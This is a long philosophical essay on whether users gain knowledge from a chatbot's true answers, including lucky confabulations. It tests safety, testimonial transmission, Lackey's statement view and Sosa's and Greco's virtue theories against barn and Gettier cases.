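Vandenburgh argues that a low overall error rate, which a reliabilist might consider sufficient for knowledge, is not enough because each judgement must also be secure against error. For example, if a model correctly reports Covid in a patient who has a lot of space above the shoulders, but would have given the same result for a healthy patient with the same spacing, the correct diagnosis was unsafe. DeGrave and colleagues tested this possibility by creating images that combined healthy lungs with the backgrounds of Covid X-rays, and the model performed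 worse on them. Vandenburgh concludes that a model can be reliable enough to justify belief without being a source of knowledge, and that users should trust a model only if they can know that its outputs are correct.

He defines safety over similar worlds in which the algorithm gives the same result. This works for diagnoses, because a different patient could easily have been healthy. It would not work for Ellis's paper or for 17 × 24, because the same result is true in every nearby world. Extending his argument to a language model's answers therefore requires the globalised condition.

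Vandenburgh warns against measuring how close two possible worlds are by the average difference between the pixels of their X-rays. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to one side, hardly anything about the world would have changed, but most of the pixels might be different. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's, the images would be identical, but many facts about the world would have to be different.

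The warning applies equally to text. Helen could have asked her question in entirely different words with almost nothing else in the world changed. The question "Who was the first head of the village school?" is about different people when it is asked in two different villages. So the similarity of two prompts, or of the model's internal representations of them, cannot by itself show whether an error was a nearby possibility.

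A model's belief can be safe even if an irrelevant feature affects the calculation behind it. In Vandenburgh's example, a model is given x and an irrelevant number y, each either 0 or 1, and has to report the value of x. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if z is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Since z is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1, the model is always right, even though y affects z. Evidence that a model used the wrong feature is therefore a reason to look for errors in nearby cases, but it doesn't prove that there are any.

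The same model can also be safe in one place and unsafe in another. Suppose a detector mistakes SARS for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, this hardly matters. Vandenburgh argues that in a hospital with many SARS patients, every Covid diagnosis is unsafe, including the correct ones, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. He suggests that a possibility is nearby if its probability is above some threshold, so which possibilities are nearby depends on the mix of patients.

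Users ask a chatbot different mixes of questions. A pupil may ask only about famous people, while Helen asks mainly about villagers who left few records. This difference need not mean that only the pupil can learn Darwin's birthday from the chatbot, because Helen knows when she is asking about Darwin. The reasoning about SARS applied because the hospital cannot tell from the result which disease a patient has. Helen is in a similar position only when she cannot tell which of her questions the model has information about, as with two equally obscure schoolteachers.

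### What could easily have been different for a language model

Whether a language model's answer is safe depends on which changes are small enough to count. The smallest is a different random draw, which could have turned 3 June into 9 October with everything else the same. Repeated sampling shows directly how the answer varies across such draws.

But random draws are also a problem for recalled answers. Suppose the model gives a wrong date for Darwin's birthday a probability of 1 in 10,000. Only one random number would have to change for Helen to receive it, just as only a few balls would have to change for a lottery ticket to win. If someone can't know that her ticket will lose because it could have won, then Helen shouldn't be able to know Darwin's birthday either. Vandenburgh's threshold could exclude such an improbable error, but it would also exclude a lottery win, so people could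 know from the odds alone that their tickets would lose. A more practical solution is for developers to make the software discard very unlikely tokens before it draws, or always take the most likely one.

The prompt could easily have been worded differently too. People choose their words without much thought, so Helen could easily have asked when the teacher "was born" instead of asking for her "birthday". The earlier conversation can also vary. Magnus, for example, asked about inductive risk before asking about the obscure thesis. We expect a model to give the same answer despite such changes more often when it recalls a fact well than when it confabulates one.

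Not every possible prompt matters, however. Someone might find a bizarre string of characters that makes the model give the wrong date for Darwin, but Vandenburgh's discussion of deliberate attacks suggests that this would not make the ordinary answer unsafe. Similarly, people can recognise zebras at an ordinary zoo even though mules painted to look like zebras can fool them. An attack matters only if it is likely enough, as it would be if Helen could easily have typed the string, or if someone had planted it in web pages that the chatbot was likely to retrieve.

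It is harder to say whether another training run counts as a close possibility. Training usually starts from random settings, and the order of the training text is often random too. A different start could have produced a model with the same information about Darwin but a different leaning about the schoolteacher, whom the text does not mention. This may still be a close possibility, even though almost every numerical setting in the model would be different. Grundmann points out, in discussing another case, that the number of differing facts does not measure distance. If Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, a great many facts would have been different, but they would all have followed from one act. The differences between two training runs could likewise all follow from one random number.

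On the other hand, we usually test an instrument as it is, without asking how it would have behaved if it had been built differently. Someone who treats this particular model as part of Helen's method will ignore other training runs. Ignoring them seems right when the model recalls a fact that many sources report, since most runs would have taught it that fact anyway.

Now suppose the developer has removed the random draw, so the software always takes the most likely token, and the model answers 3 June however Helen words her question. If we also ignore other training runs, neither the answer nor the birthday could easily have been different. Helen would be right every time she asked, so her belief can look safe.

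Suppose a publisher prints a directory with an invented birthday for everyone in the county and happens to get the schoolteacher's right. The teacher's entry will show 3 June each time Helen opens the book, but the directory is still not a source of knowledge about the teacher, because Helen could easily have looked up someone else and found a wrong date. Similarly, the model has a fixed date for each person it has no information about, and that date is almost certainly wrong. On Pritchard's version of safety, Helen's belief can therefore count as unsafe, provided that she bases it on the chatbot's answers about birthdays in general and not only on its answer about this teacher.

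Hirvelä's version has more trouble, because it counts only answers to the question of when this teacher was born, and the chatbot would never give a false one. Widening the question to people's birthdays in general would give the right result here, but it would again threaten Helen's knowledge of Darwin's birthday.

Grundmann considers a comparable case in which a clock works for only one minute a day and someone happens to look at it during that minute. "Reading this clock during its good minute" would be a perfectly safe method, but he argues that the person didn't use that method, because people normally intend to rely on a clock that works all the time, and this one does not. Similarly, Helen intends to rely on a chatbot that has information about the people she asks about, not on a fixed guess that happens to be right about one schoolteacher.

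This gives the right verdict, but it appeals to Helen's mistaken view of what the chatbot is. Safety was meant to explain her ignorance by how easily she could have been wrong, without identifying her tacit assumptions. If the model always gives the same answer, Grundmann's defence depends on Helen's mistaken assumption, just as the "no false lemmas" condition does.

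## Whether the source must know what it says

A model that answers 3 June every time still doesn't know when the schoolteacher was born. This suggests a simpler explanation of why Helen doesn't know either. She relied on the chatbot's answer, and a source cannot pass on knowledge it lacks. The explanation covers only what people learn by being told (testimony), but it requires no claim about Helen's tacit assumptions or about errors she could easily have made.

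It depends on the transmission principle, according to which testimony can pass knowledge on but not create it. In the words of Robert Audi, one of its defenders, "Testimony transmits knowledge but does not, as such, generate it." Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, divide the principle into two claims about a hearer who believes that p because a speaker said so:

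1. Sufficiency: if the speaker knows that p, and the hearer has no unanswered reason to doubt it, the hearer comes to know that p.
2. Necessity: the hearer knows that p on the speaker's word only if the speaker knows that p.

Tyler Burge holds that people who acquire a belief from others in a normal way gain knowledge if the others have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a common argument that the speaker must have knowledge for the hearer to gain it, which compares testimony with memory. I cannot know something today by remembering it if I never knew it before, and likewise I cannot know it on your word if you don't know it.

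The chatbot gave Helen the schoolteacher's correct birthday by luck. The argument that she doesn't know the birthday uses only the necessity claim that she can know it on the chatbot's word only if the chatbot knows it. The chatbot has no information about the schoolteacher, so it doesn't know the birthday, and neither does Helen.

If language models know nothing, as many philosophers believe, then requiring a source to know what it says would also prevent Helen from learning Darwin's birthday from the chatbot, even though the chatbot recalled it from reliable biographies. The requirement would rule out recalled and confabulated answers alike, so it could not explain what is wrong with confabulated answers that happen to be true. It distinguishes the two only if models know what they recall. Whether Helen learned a date would then depend on whether a machine can have knowledge, which seems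 irrelevant, since people learn the temperature from thermometers.

### Speakers who do not know what they teach

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that even human speakers need not know what they say for others to gain knowledge from it. Her example is Stella, the creationist teacher in Zhao's dilemma. Stella does not believe what she teaches about evolution and so does not know it, but her pupils seem to learn it from her. In Lackey's version, Stella works from reliable books because she thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports.

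Some defenders of transmission reply that the biologists behind Stella's books knew it. They weaken the principle so that only the first person in the chain of reports needs first-hand knowledge. Carter and Nickel describe a relay in *On Testimony and Transmission*. Rupert, who has lost his voice, has his eight-year-old son Ian phone their internet provider. Ian repeats instructions he does not understand, and Rupert fixes the connection. Strict defenders of the original principle would call this hearsay, because Ian only passes on a message.

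The chain version suits language models much better than the original. A chatbot that recalls Darwin's birthday is in Ian's position. When it confabulates the schoolteacher's birthday, it is like Ian making up an instruction that happened to work after the line went dead.

| Correct answer | Who knew it first-hand | Did their knowledge reach the chatbot's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin's birthday | His family | Yes, through records and biographies |
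| The schoolteacher's birthday | The teacher's family | No |
| Ellis's paper exists | Ellis | No |
| 12 × 12 is 144 | People who worked it out | Yes, through multiplication tables |
| 17 × 24 is 408 | People who worked it out | No |

Somebody knew the answer in every row, so the verdicts depend on whether the chatbot's answer came from that knowledge. The chain version therefore relies on the same kind of link as the explanatory account.

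It also faces counterexamples. Peter Graham imagines another creationist teacher, Mr Jones, who understands fossils well. On a school trip he finds one and correctly tells his pupils that the extinct creature lived there millions of years ago. He does not believe this himself, and nobody else has seen the fossil, so if the pupils know that the creature lived there, they are the first to know it.

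A model can produce a similar case by combining texts. Suppose one writer records that the schoolteacher was born on the day the village school opened, and another records that the school opened on 3 June. A model that combines these gives a well-supported birthday that neither writer knew. Burge replies to such cases that the knowledge can belong to the chain collectively, even if nobody in it has all of it. Carter and Nickel worry that this is dogmatic. Scientific instruments can give their readings in ordinary language, and users learn from them without anyone insisting that the instruments know anything.

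Lackey's other main counterexample, the consistent liar, does not depend on a speaker with good evidence. Bertha has a brain injury that makes her lie about the animals she sees. A surgeon cannot repair it, so he secretly creates a second injury that makes her misidentify animals in a pattern that matches her lies. Now, nearly every time she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse and says it was a deer, intending to deceive. Her neighbour Henry believes her when she reports a deer. Lackey holds that Henry knows there was a deer, although Bertha does not.

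Two errors also cancelled in the chatbot's calculation of 17 × 24, but they would not have cancelled with different numbers, whereas Bertha's errors cancel almost every time. Bertha's case is so strange that some readers may not trust their intuitions about it, but it at least shows that a source can be reliable without having any true beliefs about what it reports.

Audi has a different reply to Stella's case. He argues that if the pupils rely on her word alone, they do not know, because she would teach whatever the school required. If they also have reason to think that the school teaches only truths, they do know, but not purely from testimony.

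The second half of this reply is awkward for the transmission diagnosis. Helen believes the chatbot because of its record. She treats its output as a reliable sign, much as someone might predict the weather from the behaviour of animals. Defenders of transmission agree that a sign need not know anything, so their principle does not apply to her beliefs about the schoolteacher and Darwin. It does apply to Owen, who simply takes the chatbot's word, but on many views his belief was never justified.

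### Whether the statement is reliable

Lackey concludes that hearers learn from a speaker's words and not from the speaker's beliefs. Her condition is that the statement must be reliably connected to the truth. She did not develop this view for chatbots, and *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) lists her among those who deny that machines can testify. But her condition does not mention the speaker's mind, so it is easy to apply to chatbots.

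Another of Lackey's cases, "almost a liar", is the nearest human parallel to confabulation. Jill tells Phil that she saw an orca while boating. She did see one, she is very reliable about whales, and Phil has good reasons to trust her. But she wants to promote a whale-watching business and would have reported an orca even if she had not seen one. Lackey holds that Phil does not know. If she is right, sufficiency is false too, because Jill's knowledge was not enough to give Phil knowledge.

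Similarly, the chatbot would have answered 3 June whatever day the schoolteacher was born. The main difference is that Jill knows about the orca, whereas the chatbot has no information about the teacher. A variant by Wright is a little closer to confabulation. The speaker still knows the fact, but she states it only because it suits her for the listener to believe it, so the fact plays no part in producing the statement.

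The sotto voce blog post *Testimony Without a Testifier* suggests that AI output in general may resemble Jill's report more than Bertha's, because a model sounds equally confident whether or not it is right. This confuses the tone of an answer with its content. If Darwin had been born on another day, the chatbot would have given a different date in the same tone.

Lackey's view thus separates recalled answers from confabulated ones without crediting the model with knowledge, but it needs an account of what makes a statement reliable. We could ask, as with Jill, whether the source would still have made the statement if it were false. Like sensitivity, that test does not work for arithmetic. There we have to ask whether the source gets similar questions right, and then decide which questions are similar.

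In a case by Christopher Peacocke, Mary sometimes finds out whether it is raining by looking and sometimes deduces it from astrology. Peacocke holds that a friend cannot learn from her that it is raining, even on a day when she has looked. A chatbot similarly recalls some answers and confabulates others. If Peacocke is right, a chatbot's confabulations about villagers might also prevent a user from learning from its recalled answer about Darwin.

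The two cases differ in how easily the bad method could have produced this particular statement. Mary could have used astrology to answer today's question about the rain. The chatbot is very unlikely to have confabulated Darwin's birthday, though it might have confabulated a minor poet's if it recalls that date only when the user words the question in a certain way. Lackey's view gives sensible results if we judge reliability one question at a time. If we judge it over all dates, a chatbot that gets 95% of them right makes a reliable statement even when it guesses the schoolteacher's birthday. This is the generality problem again, applied to the chatbot's statements instead of Helen's way of forming beliefs.

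### Goldberg's milk carton

Sanford Goldberg argued in 2005 that a hearer can gain knowledge from unsafe testimony, meaning a statement that could easily have been false. In his example, Frank pours away any milk left in the fridge every morning at 7:30 and puts the empty carton back. One day he forgets that he has bought milk and leaves it there. At 7:40 his guest Mary, who does not know about this habit, sees the carton and tells her son Sonny that there is milk in the fridge. Her statement is true, though it would have been false on most mornings.

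But Frank is also in the kitchen and would have spoken up if the carton had been empty. Sonny could not easily have been left with a false belief, so Goldberg holds that Sonny knows there is milk, although Mary did not know it. Graham and Bachman point out that Frank's presence protects Mary's belief as well as Sonny's, so both may come to know there is milk at the moment when Frank would have corrected her.

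Software could do for a chatbot what Frank does for Mary. Suppose the software looks up every reference in a reliable library catalogue and deletes any it cannot find before the user sees the answer. The model composes the reference to Ellis's paper without any information about it, and the software finds the paper and lets the reference through. Helen doesn't know about the check. If Sonny knows that there is milk, she knows that the paper exists, even though the model's reference matched it by luck. Lackey could agree by counting the answer on the screen, not the model's draft, as the statement. But the check confirms only that the paper exists, so if Helen also believes that it supports the claim about harvest time, she may still be right only by luck.

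Users can also filter answers themselves. In Iizuka's simple model, a chatbot's statements are true with probability a, and the user correctly sorts both true and false statements with probability b. The chance that a statement the user accepts is true is then

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If a chatbot is right 60% of the time and a user correctly sorts its true answers from its false ones 90% of the time, about 93% of the answers the user accepts will be true. Iizuka stresses that nobody yet knows how well people filter AI output, since it may not show the signs of error that people look for in human speakers.

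Filtering does little to make confabulated birthdays reliable. If the chance that a confabulated date is correct (a) is 1/365, a user who sorted dates correctly 90% of the time (b) would be right about only 2.4% of the dates she accepted. In practice she would do worse, because nothing about "3 June" shows whether it is correct. If she tosses a coin, b is 50% and the chance that an accepted date is correct stays at 1 in 365.

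### Whether chatbot output is testimony at all

Some philosophers deny that a chatbot testifies. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that theories of testimony assume a human speaker, while theories of instruments deal with signs such as a fuel gauge or a green light and neglect what a sentence means. Freiman proposes a third category, technology-based beliefs, which covers both the machinery and the content of its output. Iizuka objects that Freiman does not say when such a belief is justified or counts as knowledge. Without those conditions, the category includes Helen's beliefs about Darwin and the schoolteacher but does not distinguish between them.

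Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further, arguing that the output of current chatbots is literally meaningless. On leading theories, words have meaning because speakers intend to communicate, follow social conventions or stand in the right causal relation to what the words refer to. Mallory argues that chatbots do none of these things, and that users make believe that the chatbot is speaking to them.

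Make-believe can teach people about the world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where Crotone is. Mallory thinks that people gain knowledge from chatbots in a similar way, through "quasi-testimony", and compares chatbots to scientific instruments. But the remark teaches the listener something only because it is based on information about where Crotone is. If a speaker without that information guessed the right spot, the listener would imagine the same thing, but their belief would be true only by luck.

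Neither view changes the verdict on the lucky date, but both weaken the argument from transmission, because a principle about testimony does not apply to output that isn't testimony. If models know nothing, the original principle either counts against both recalled and confabulated answers or applies to neither.

### DuVall's case against testimonial knowledge from models

DuVall assesses model output as testimony because people use it that way, and concludes that a model cannot be a credible ordinary testifier. A belief based only on its word is therefore unjustified and cannot be testimonial knowledge. DuVall takes a milder position in the introduction to the thesis, where people can trust a model as a testifier if they do a lot of work to assess it.

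DuVall gives different reasons for different theories of testimony. Some theories require positive evidence that a speaker is sincere and competent, but a model has no body language or tone of voice to assess. A model also nearly always answers, so an answer is little evidence that it has any information. Other theories allow trust by default, but learning that a model picks likely tokens may always be a reason to withdraw that trust.

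The third argument uses Lackey's own theory, which requires the hearer to be in surroundings suited to receiving reliable testimony, as well as requiring the statement itself to be reliable. In one of Lackey's examples, Marvin asks Alfred what city he is in, and Alfred correctly says Smithville. Anyone else in Smithville would have lied, so Marvin was lucky to ask Alfred and does not know where he is. DuVall argues that using a language model is similar, because studies have found models unreliable on a wide range of topics.

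The comparison fits the case of one genuine citation among fabricated ones. If Helen by chance picked the one reference on the list that the model had recalled, Lackey's condition implies that she does not know the paper exists, even though the model's statement about it had a good source. The comparison fits Darwin's birthday much less well, because Marvin could easily have asked a liar the same question, whereas a user who asks about Darwin is in little danger of receiving a confabulated date. An error rate averaged over many topics does not show that the surroundings are bad for every question.

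DuVall also argues that a model could be a credible expert in a particular subject, because it could meet eight of eleven criteria, including a good track record and approval from human experts. This seems to conflict with the claim that nobody can justifiably believe something merely because the model says it. One explanation DuVall offers is that tests of expertise are based on results, whereas theories of testimony also take into account how the source reached them. If two laboratories made equally accurate predictions, one through careful research and the other by consulting a magic 8-ball, DuVall thinks we should trust the first more and perhaps not trust the second at all.

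The same reasoning helps to explain why Helen does not know the schoolteacher's birthday, since the chatbot had no good way of reaching the answer, even though it was correct. DuVall describes the process as "picking likely tokens", but that also describes how the chatbot recalled the answer about Darwin. We can tell the two cases apart by asking whether information about the person's birth made those tokens likely.

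## Whether the success is due to competence

A laboratory that gets accurate predictions from a magic 8-ball is successful but not skilful. Virtue epistemologists find a similar fault in Gettier cases. They treat knowledge as an achievement, so a true belief is knowledge only if the believer reached the truth through competence rather than luck.

### The archer and the two gusts

Ernest Sosa introduced the safety condition, but he later replaced it with a condition about competence. He compares forming a belief to shooting an arrow, and he judges a shot in three ways:

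- It is accurate if it hits the target.
- It is adroit if it shows the archer's skill.
- It is apt if it hits the target because of that skill.

A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. Suppose a skilled archer shoots straight at the target, a gust blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back. The arrow hits the target, but only because of the second gust. Zagzebski's recipe for Gettier cases has the same structure, with bad luck followed by good luck.

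For Sosa, a belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if the believer formed it competently, and apt if it is true because of that competence. He holds that knowledge, in its basic form, is apt belief. Gettier's Smith reasons competently about Jones and reaches a true conclusion, but the conclusion is true because of the coins in Smith's own pocket, so his belief is not apt.

John Greco similarly holds that knowledge is success we can credit to the believer's ability. Ability plays some part in almost every true belief, but we credit it only if it is an important part of the explanation for the success. In the same way, a fire needs oxygen, but we usually explain it by mentioning the spark. In Smith's case, the important part of the explanation is the coincidence.

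Both theories handle the arithmetic case more easily than simple safety does. Helen could not have been wrong in believing that 17 × 24 is 408, but we can still ask why the chatbot got the answer right, and the explanation is that two errors cancelled.

### Whose competence counts

Helen was competent when she asked about the schoolteacher. She had tested the chatbot, found that it was nearly always right, and read its answer correctly. She did the same when she asked about Darwin, so the cases must differ in whether her competence explains her success. Choosing a source with a good record usually leads to the truth because such a source usually has information about what it reports. The chatbot had information about Darwin, but when Helen asked about the schoolteacher, her sensible choice of source led her to a guess that happened to be right.

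The model's competence therefore matters too. A machine can be competent without having beliefs, if competence is a disposition to answer a certain kind of question correctly in suitable conditions. A pocket calculator has this disposition for arithmetic.

| Example | What the model did competently | Is Helen's success due to competence? |
|---|---|---|
| The lucky date | Produced a date in the right form | No |
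| The matching reference | Composed a plausible reference | No |
| Cancelling errors (408) | Chose a sound method and added correctly | No |
| Idle reasoning (144) | Recalled the product | Yes |
| Genuine citation among fabricated ones | Recalled the paper | Disputed |

The table oversimplifies the case in which a confabulated reference matches a real paper. The model's competence helps explain the match, because the model has learned what titles in this field look like and would almost never match a real paper otherwise. But this is competence at producing plausible references, and very few of those would match a real paper in every detail, so the match is due much more to coincidence.

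The model's two errors cancelled out much as the two gusts did, since an error in one product raised the total by ten and an error in the other lowered it by ten. But the wind comes from outside the archer, whereas both errors were the model's own. A closer comparison is an archer who, on a single shot, happens to aim too far to the left and to pull the arrow to the right as she releases it. She hits the target because her two mistakes cancel out, not because of her skill.

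It is less clear what competence theories imply about informed guesses. A model that answers "Italian" because of Marta Rossi's surname is right partly because it has learned something true about surnames. Sosa discusses a patient at an eye test who thinks he is guessing once the letters become too blurred for him to feel sure of them, but who is always right. Sosa allows that the patient knows the letters in one sense, though not in the fuller sense that involves a considered judgement. But the patient's eyes respond to the letters, whereas the model responds to nothing about Rossi except her name. Anyone who counts both guesses as apt has to accept that skill at guessing what is probable can be enough for basic knowledge.

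### Lackey's dilemma

Jennifer Lackey argues that no single standard of credit gives the right results for both testimony and Gettier cases. In her main example, Morris arrives at the Chicago railway station and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. The passer-by knows the city very well and gives him perfect directions. Morris surely comes to know where the tower is, but the passer-by's ability explains his success far better than Morris's own.

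If the believer's ability must be the main explanation of why the belief is true, Morris does not know where the tower is, and people hardly ever learn anything by being told. If a modest contribution is enough, Morris knows, but so do people in Gettier cases, who often contribute more than he did. Helen took far more trouble over her source than Morris took over his, so she would know the schoolteacher's birthday under the lenient standard, but under the demanding one she would not know even Darwin's.

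Greco replies with an example from football. A team-mate sends Ted a brilliant pass, and Ted scores with an easy shot. Ted deserves credit for the goal, even though the pass took much more skill. He would deserve none if the ball had bounced in off his head while he wasn't paying attention. So a person can earn credit for a success without contributing the most to it, and Morris can earn it by choosing a suitable person to ask and understanding the answer.

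This shows that an easy contribution can earn credit, but it doesn't address a date that is correct by luck. Suppose a defender kicks the ball away without looking, it lands at Ted's feet, and he taps it in. Ted still gets credit for the goal. Similarly, Helen did her part properly, and the schoolteacher's birthday she received was correct by luck. If knowledge required only the kind of credit Ted gets, she would know the date. Greco therefore needs a requirement on the speaker's contribution as well as the hearer's. His later work supplies one by treating testimony as a joint achievement, in which both must do their parts competently.

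Sosa gives a similar answer using American football. A quarterback who throws a touchdown pass deserves part of the credit, but the touchdown owes more to the competence of the whole team. In the same way, a hearer's belief can be true because of a competence that several people share, and the hearer needs only part of the credit in order to know.

The joint view avoids both sides of the dilemma. Morris knows the way because he and the passer-by were both competent. Helen knows Darwin's birthday because she chose her source well and the model recalled the date. When she asked about the schoolteacher, the model did not supply its share of the competence. On this view, the model does not have to know anything. Other software can also contribute. For example, an automatic catalogue check can supply the competence that the model lacked when it composed the reference to Ellis's paper.

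The joint view still needs a minimum standard of skill for the hearer. When the chatbot tells Owen Darwin's birthday, the model answers competently, but Owen believes whatever appears on the screen. He is a little like Ted when the ball bounces in off his head. If the hearer must have some skill, Owen doesn't know Darwin's birthday. If almost none is required, he can learn from any competent source, even if he would have believed an incompetent one just as readily.

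### Competent answers with incompetent explanations

Chacón Sartori applies Sosa's distinction to language models and concludes that their outputs can be accurate without being apt. His example is the program that ran faster after the model recommended vectorisation for an incorrect reason. He warns against relying on systems "whose successes are systematically lucky".

The lucky date shows that the general claim is right, but a wrong explanation does not by itself show that a success was lucky. An experienced baker may tell by smell when a loaf is done but sincerely believe that she goes by its colour. Her explanation is false, but her judgement is apt because her sense of smell produced it. Likewise, if the chatbot that answered 144 recalls the other products in the multiplication table just as well, its answer is due to a reliable memory, and only the working is faulty.

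Some of Chacón Sartori's own descriptions support this reading. He classes the vectorisation case as "competent confabulation" and says the model shows know-how without knowing why its actions work, which suggests its success wasn't simply luck. He could reply that this know-how is only general advice, which the model did not fit to the program. The recommendation would then be an informed guess, and whether it was apt would depend on how often such advice helps with similar programs.

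He also contrasts models with skilled craftsmen who cannot say how they do their work. He considers the craftsmen's silence honest, whereas a model offers a fluent explanation whether or not it reflects what produced the answer. This is a good reason to distrust the explanations, and it matters for Tom, who relied on the faulty working for 144. Tom competently added two wrong products. If the model wrote 14 because it had already recalled 144, then its recall and Tom's addition together explain why his total is right. On a lenient joint theory, he therefore knows the answer. A defender of a stricter one could object that Tom did his own part badly, since he accepted that 12 × 10 is 130.

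### One real barn and one genuine citation

Alvin Goldman published the barn façade case in 1976 and later credited the idea to Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through the countryside when he sees a barn in good light and says that it is a barn. He does not know that the district is full of façades that look exactly like barns from the road, or that he is looking at the only real barn among them. Goldman concluded that Henry does not know it is a barn, because he could not have told it apart from a façade. The case counted against Goldman's own causal theory, since the barn causes Henry's belief in the ordinary way.

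Henry's belief seems apt, because his good eyesight leads him to the truth, but it is unsafe, because he could easily have looked at a façade. Sosa accepts that Henry has "animal knowledge", his term for apt belief. An archer's shot can likewise be apt even if a gust could easily have spoiled it but didn't. Henry lacks "reflective knowledge", which also requires an apt belief that the original belief is apt. He assumes that he can recognise a barn by looking, but in this district he has no competent way of telling when that assumption holds.

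The result is similar on Sosa's view for the genuine citation. The model recalled the paper and Helen read the reference correctly, so she has animal knowledge that the paper exists. She also correctly assumes that the model recalled this reference. But she would have assumed the same about the dozen invented ones, so she lacks reflective knowledge.

Greco denies that Henry knows, because he holds that people have abilities only relative to an environment. A footballer who reliably scores penalties in ordinary weather may not do so in a monsoon. Similarly, Henry can identify barns in ordinary countryside but not among façades. By the same reasoning, Helen's way of finding papers works on lists where most references are genuine, but not on this one.

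But the comparison between the barn and the citation is imperfect. Other people built the façades, which have no effect on Henry's eyesight, whereas the same model recalled the genuine reference and invented the rest, so the inventions are evidence about its competence. If the relevant competence is producing references on this subject, the model has very little, since it was right once in thirteen attempts. But it may be excellent at recalling this particular paper, because it might name the paper every time while inventing different references to go with it. Sosa's verdict therefore depends on how we describe the competence, just as the reliabilist's verdict depended on how we describe the process.

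### Requiring both safety and ability

Pritchard holds that excluding luck is not enough for knowledge, so he combines safety with a requirement of ability. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, explains that on this view a belief is knowledge only if it is safe and its truth is due in significant part, though not necessarily mostly, to the believer's ability. Henry meets the ability condition but not the safety condition, so he does not know. The view also answers Lackey, because the safety condition excludes the Gettier cases and the ability condition can therefore be lenient enough for Morris to count as knowing the way.

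Pritchard keeps an ability condition because of a case in which a man named Temp reads a broken thermometer that varies at random. A hidden helper watches the thermometer and adjusts the heating so that the room always matches it. Temp could not easily be wrong, but his ability does not explain why he is right. The same could happen with a chatbot if a hidden helper read each reference the chatbot invented and published a matching paper before the user saw the answer. The user's beliefs would be safe, but the papers would match the references because of the helper, not because of any competence in the user or the model.

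Pritchard later replaced the anti-luck condition with an anti-risk condition. Matthews illustrates the change with his example of a student who remembers that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066 but whose confidence varies, so she could easily have doubted herself and formed no belief. An anti-luck condition that counts this possibility as a failure implies that she does not know the date. The anti-risk condition counts only false beliefs as failures, so it allows that she knows it.

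This distinction is useful for assessing chatbots that sometimes decline to answer. Suppose a model recalls a minor poet's birthday on one attempt but would have declined on the next. Helen could easily have formed no belief, but not a false one, so she can know the date under the anti-risk condition. Pritchard's change may be smaller than Matthews suggests, though, because Pritchard's 2015 paper already defined the relevant luck in terms of false beliefs.

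### Whether one fake is enough

Matthews argues that the anti-risk view leads to scepticism about online videos, because of deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated videos of things that never happened. In one of his examples, a hacker has added fake tumours to all but one of the scans in a batch. Derek, a radiologist, happens to examine the untouched scan and correctly concludes that it shows no tumour. He could easily have picked another scan and been wrong, so he is in Henry's position. The argument continues in four steps:

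1. If the batch contained only one altered scan, Derek could still easily have picked it, so his true beliefs about the other scans would be unsafe.
2. The internet resembles that batch, because most videos are genuine but a few are convincing deepfakes.
3. A person who watches a genuine video could therefore easily have watched a deepfake and believed it.
4. On the anti-risk view, then, nobody gains knowledge from online videos.

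On Pritchard's account, even a very improbable event, such as a lottery win, can be a close possibility, so he cannot answer the objection just by saying that deepfakes are rare.

The weak point is the move from the second step to the third. Mistakes can be easier to make with one collection than with another, even if both contain a similar mixture of real and fake items. Derek's next scan might be the altered one, but someone who opens a broadcaster's own recording of a speech might not easily have opened a deepfake instead. Matthews replies that people are poor at spotting fakes. According to his account of one experiment, radiologists failed to identify fake tumours 90% of the time, and still misdiagnosed 60% of the altered scans after a warning. This shows that they could not detect the fakes by looking, but viewers might still be able to avoid fakes by choosing where their videos come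 from.

Matthews also suggests that Pritchard would say that Henry has knowledge if the district contained only one façade, because such a district is very different from the original one. But safety depends on what could easily have happened in Henry's actual surroundings, not on how different they are from the original district. If the only façade stands next to the real barn, Henry could easily have looked at it instead. Whether a single fake prevents knowledge depends on how easily the believer could have relied on it.

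The same argument would rule out knowledge from any chatbot that occasionally invents a reference, and perhaps from any printed bibliography with an occasional untraceable entry. Pritchard's 2015 definition could avoid this result, because it counts a belief as lucky only if the error occurs in a wide class of close worlds. One invented reference among thousands does not seem to create a wide class. But one winning lottery ticket among millions doesn't either, so the definition would also not count the belief that a ticket will lose as lucky. Pritchard gives extra weight to the closest worlds, which helps with the lottery, but then a single invented reference could again rule out knowledge.

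One alternative Matthews considers is Greco's theory, which requires an ability to produce true beliefs almost always, so a few fakes need not prevent knowledge. Matthews also recommends that people develop a "digital sensibility", a trained habit of judging which online content to trust. It draws on traits such as persistence in checking facts, and would increase the user's share of the competence. It would help Helen more if it led her to look up references than if it only made her better at judging how they read, because the invented ones look just like the genuine one.

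### What people say about barn cases

Philosophers often treat it as obvious that Henry lacks knowledge, but most participants in experiments disagree. Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues replaced the barns with houses in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*. Gerald drives with his son through an area where a tornado has destroyed most of the buildings and residents have put up façades in their place. He correctly identifies a cow and one of the surviving houses. Each participant read one version of the story and rated whether Gerald knew that he had seen the cow or the house, from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows").

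The researchers recruited 234 people in public places in New Jersey and New York. They analysed the answers of the 169 who agreed that Gerald had seen the object and believed that he had. The table gives the average ratings.

| Object | Gerald had met no façades yet | Gerald had already met many façades |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 5.05 | 5.19 |
| House | 4.11 | 4.51 |

People rated Gerald's knowledge of the house somewhat lower than his knowledge of the cow, but still well above the midpoint of 3. The ratings did not change significantly when Gerald had already passed more façades. This is weak evidence about whether the share of fakes matters, because the two versions did not differ in how many façades stood in the area.

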